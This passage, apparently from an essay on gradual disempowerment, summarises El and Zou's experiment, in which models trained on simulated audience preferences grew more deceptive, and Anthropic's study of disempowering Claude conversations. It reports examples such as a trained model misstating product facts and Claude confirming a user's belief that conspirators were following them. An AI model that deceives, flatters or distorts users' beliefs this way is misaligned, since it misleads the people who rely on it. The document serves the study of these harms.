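El and Zou used two fairly small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches from real product descriptions, campaign statements from the biographies of real candidates, and social media posts from news articles. They instructed the models to stay truthful. For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people chose the one they preferred. GPT-4o-mini played these people, each with a different personality. El and Zou then trained the model on whichever message won the majority. In a second version, they also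 trained it to predict what the audience thought of both messages.

They tested the trained models on 1,024 new items for each job. The simulated audience compared the messages each model wrote before and after training, and GPT-4o checked the messages for deception and other harmful content. The table shows results for the second version of the training. "Deceptive" means that a sales pitch misrepresented the product, or that a statement or post contained disinformation.

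| Job | Model | Comparisons won after training | Deceptive messages before | Deceptive messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases. Some changes were small but clear. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention silicone, and another changed "at least 78" deaths in a bombing to 80. Campaign statements also became more populist. But Llama's social media posts became more accurate, and Qwen's sales pitches became more deceptive while winning almost no extra customers, so success and deception did not always increase together.

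The percentages can make the effect sound larger than it was. Qwen's rate of misleading sales pitches rose by about 40 per cent, from roughly 9 pitches in 1,024 to 13. The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, income and similar facts instead of by personality, misleading pitches and populism still increased on average, but election disinformation did not, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

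El and Zou tested one result on real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56 per cent), closely matching the simulation. However, they point out that real customers can look things up and punish a seller who lies, which the simulated customers could not do.

An honest seller might also have won most of the customers that Llama gained. After training, only 2.6 per cent of Llama's sales pitches were misleading. Even if every one had won its comparison outright, they would account for little more than one percentage point of the model's six-point gain. Unless the checker missed a lot of subtler exaggeration, most of the gain must have come from something else, perhaps a livelier style. This result is closer to Christiano's belief that people can compete without giving up much than to Dafoe's steep trade-off, but it comes from only one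 model in one simulated market.

El and Zou's experiment shows a single system becoming misaligned under pressure, though they present the results as a warning about market competition and call for stronger governance. Both messages in each training contest came from the same model, and no rival company reacted to what it did. A monopoly that trained its model on sales figures would create the same pressure. The experiment is a good small model of part 1 of Christiano's post, in which training improves what people can measure to the detriment of what they want. Competition may explain why a company would train a model this way, but the experiment did not test that. It also did not include an honest system whose owner had to choose between keeping it and keeping up with a rival.

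### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest attempt to measure disempowerment in real use. It analyzed 1.5 million conversations with the company's Claude models from one week of December 2025. Two of its four authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*.

They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person has false beliefs about the world, makes value judgements that are not really their own, or acts against their own values. Suppose someone wants to protect a forest from a building project. An AI system could disempower them in each of these ways by telling them that the forest is worthless scrub, talking them into caring less about it, or writing a letter to the council that does not reflect their views.

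A conversation seldom reveals what a person truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for these harms. One Claude model filtered out conversations of little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A stronger Claude model rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". Over 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard on such a short scale.

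Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort someone's beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these, Claude confirmed a user's belief that conspirators were following them. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those about software. Conversations about software made up around 40 per cent of all use.

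Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or cancelled subscriptions because of it. In 0.018 per cent, users had acted in a way that did not reflect their values. Some had sent a message that Claude wrote and later regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, since people who regret something may never return to tell the chatbot.

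Among more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, the share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025. New Claude models came out at about that time, but the increase was gradual. Users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have started leaving ratings. The study cannot separate these explanations.

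Users rated conversations with disempowering potential more positively than average. Even those who seemed to have adopted false beliefs rated their conversations highly, while those who had acted against their own values on Claude's advice tended to rate theirs poorly. A company that trained its models directly on these ratings might therefore teach them to mislead people, as Christiano's account of measurable goals would predict.

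Sharma and colleagues tested whether a preference model that helps to train Anthropic's Claude favours disempowering replies. A preference model predicts which replies people would favour. The researchers wrote 360 conversations designed to tempt a model into disempowering replies, collected 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to pick the best ones. Picking from a larger number of replies made disempowering ones neither much more nor much less common, which suggests that the preference model neither rewarded the problem nor corrected it.

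Like El and Zou, Sharma and colleagues studied faults that arise between one system and its user. Whether Claude is misaligned in these cases depends partly on what people mean by the word. When someone asks for a message to send to an ex-partner and Claude writes one, it has done what they asked, but it has not served them well if they would have been happier finding their own words. Under either meaning, Anthropic can fix the fault by training Claude differently, without waiting for anyone else. Other companies could gain users by offering more flattering chatbots, but the study did not look at competition.

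Sharma and colleagues suggest a link to gradual disempowerment. They expect people to compete with teams of humans and AI systems before they compete with AI systems alone. If those teams work faster but their output reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from what people want even while people still do part of it.

Their measure would miss most of the later stages. They do not count losing a skill as disempowerment unless it affects how well someone can understand the world or act on their values, nor do they count living in a world that ignores those values. An accountant might lose her job to an AI system, understand exactly why, and spend her days in ways she believes in. By this definition she is fully empowered, although she has no influence left over the economy. Kulveit and colleagues were mainly worried about people like her. The low rate for software is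 not very reassuring either, because someone can hand over a great deal of economically important work without forming any false beliefs.

### Who owns the problem

A group can publish a paper about slow failure without taking responsibility for the problem. A technical owner should have a named team, a budget, a metric, and a way of telling success from failure. A team without a budget may move on after one paper, and one with a budget but no metric can spend it on anything loosely related to the subject.

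| Programme | Named team | Budget | Metric | Way of telling success from failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative AI Foundation | Yes, with 11 staff | $15 million | Yes, for cooperation between agents | Partly, through contest scores |
| 2026 call on groups of agents | Five funders, with research teams to follow | Up to $10 million | Not yet | Only for each project separately |
| Research following *Gradual Disempowerment* | Several authors at different institutions | Unclear | Several proposals | Not yet |
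| Anthropic's study of conversations | Four authors | Unclear | Yes, for individual users | Yes, for individual users |

The foundation comes closest to taking responsibility for a problem, but that problem is cooperation, and very cooperative AI systems could still leave people out. Tilli explains that most of its grants will take years to show any effect, so its first impact report mostly describes activities. The foundation can count its summer schools and fellows but doesn't yet know whether they have made AI safer.

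The 2026 call is funded and has a clear subject, and the funders may choose a team that focuses on slow failure. But Google DeepMind acknowledges that researchers lack the tools to predict, measure and monitor sudden changes in how large groups of agents behave. A slow change in how much people matter to those agents would probably be harder to detect.

Anthropic's study has the best metric. Sharma and colleagues published their instructions for rating conversations, so another company could apply them to its own chatbot, and Anthropic could check whether its next model does better. The companies are therefore plausible owners of a related problem, the harm chatbots do to individual users' judgement. Google DeepMind and others who work on scalable oversight likewise own part of the problem as Christiano described it.

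None of these programmes clearly covers the question on which Christiano and Critch disagreed, which is whether people could lose control even if every AI system served its owner. Researchers could study it with existing methods. They could simulate a market in which each company's AI system reliably follows its board's wishes, let the boards give up meetings to gain speed, and record how often a board can still change an important decision. Christiano's view would look stronger if the boards kept that power, and Critch's would if they lost it while their systems still followed their wishes. In the second case, researchers could use the same simulation to test whether an agreement between the companies restored the boards' power.
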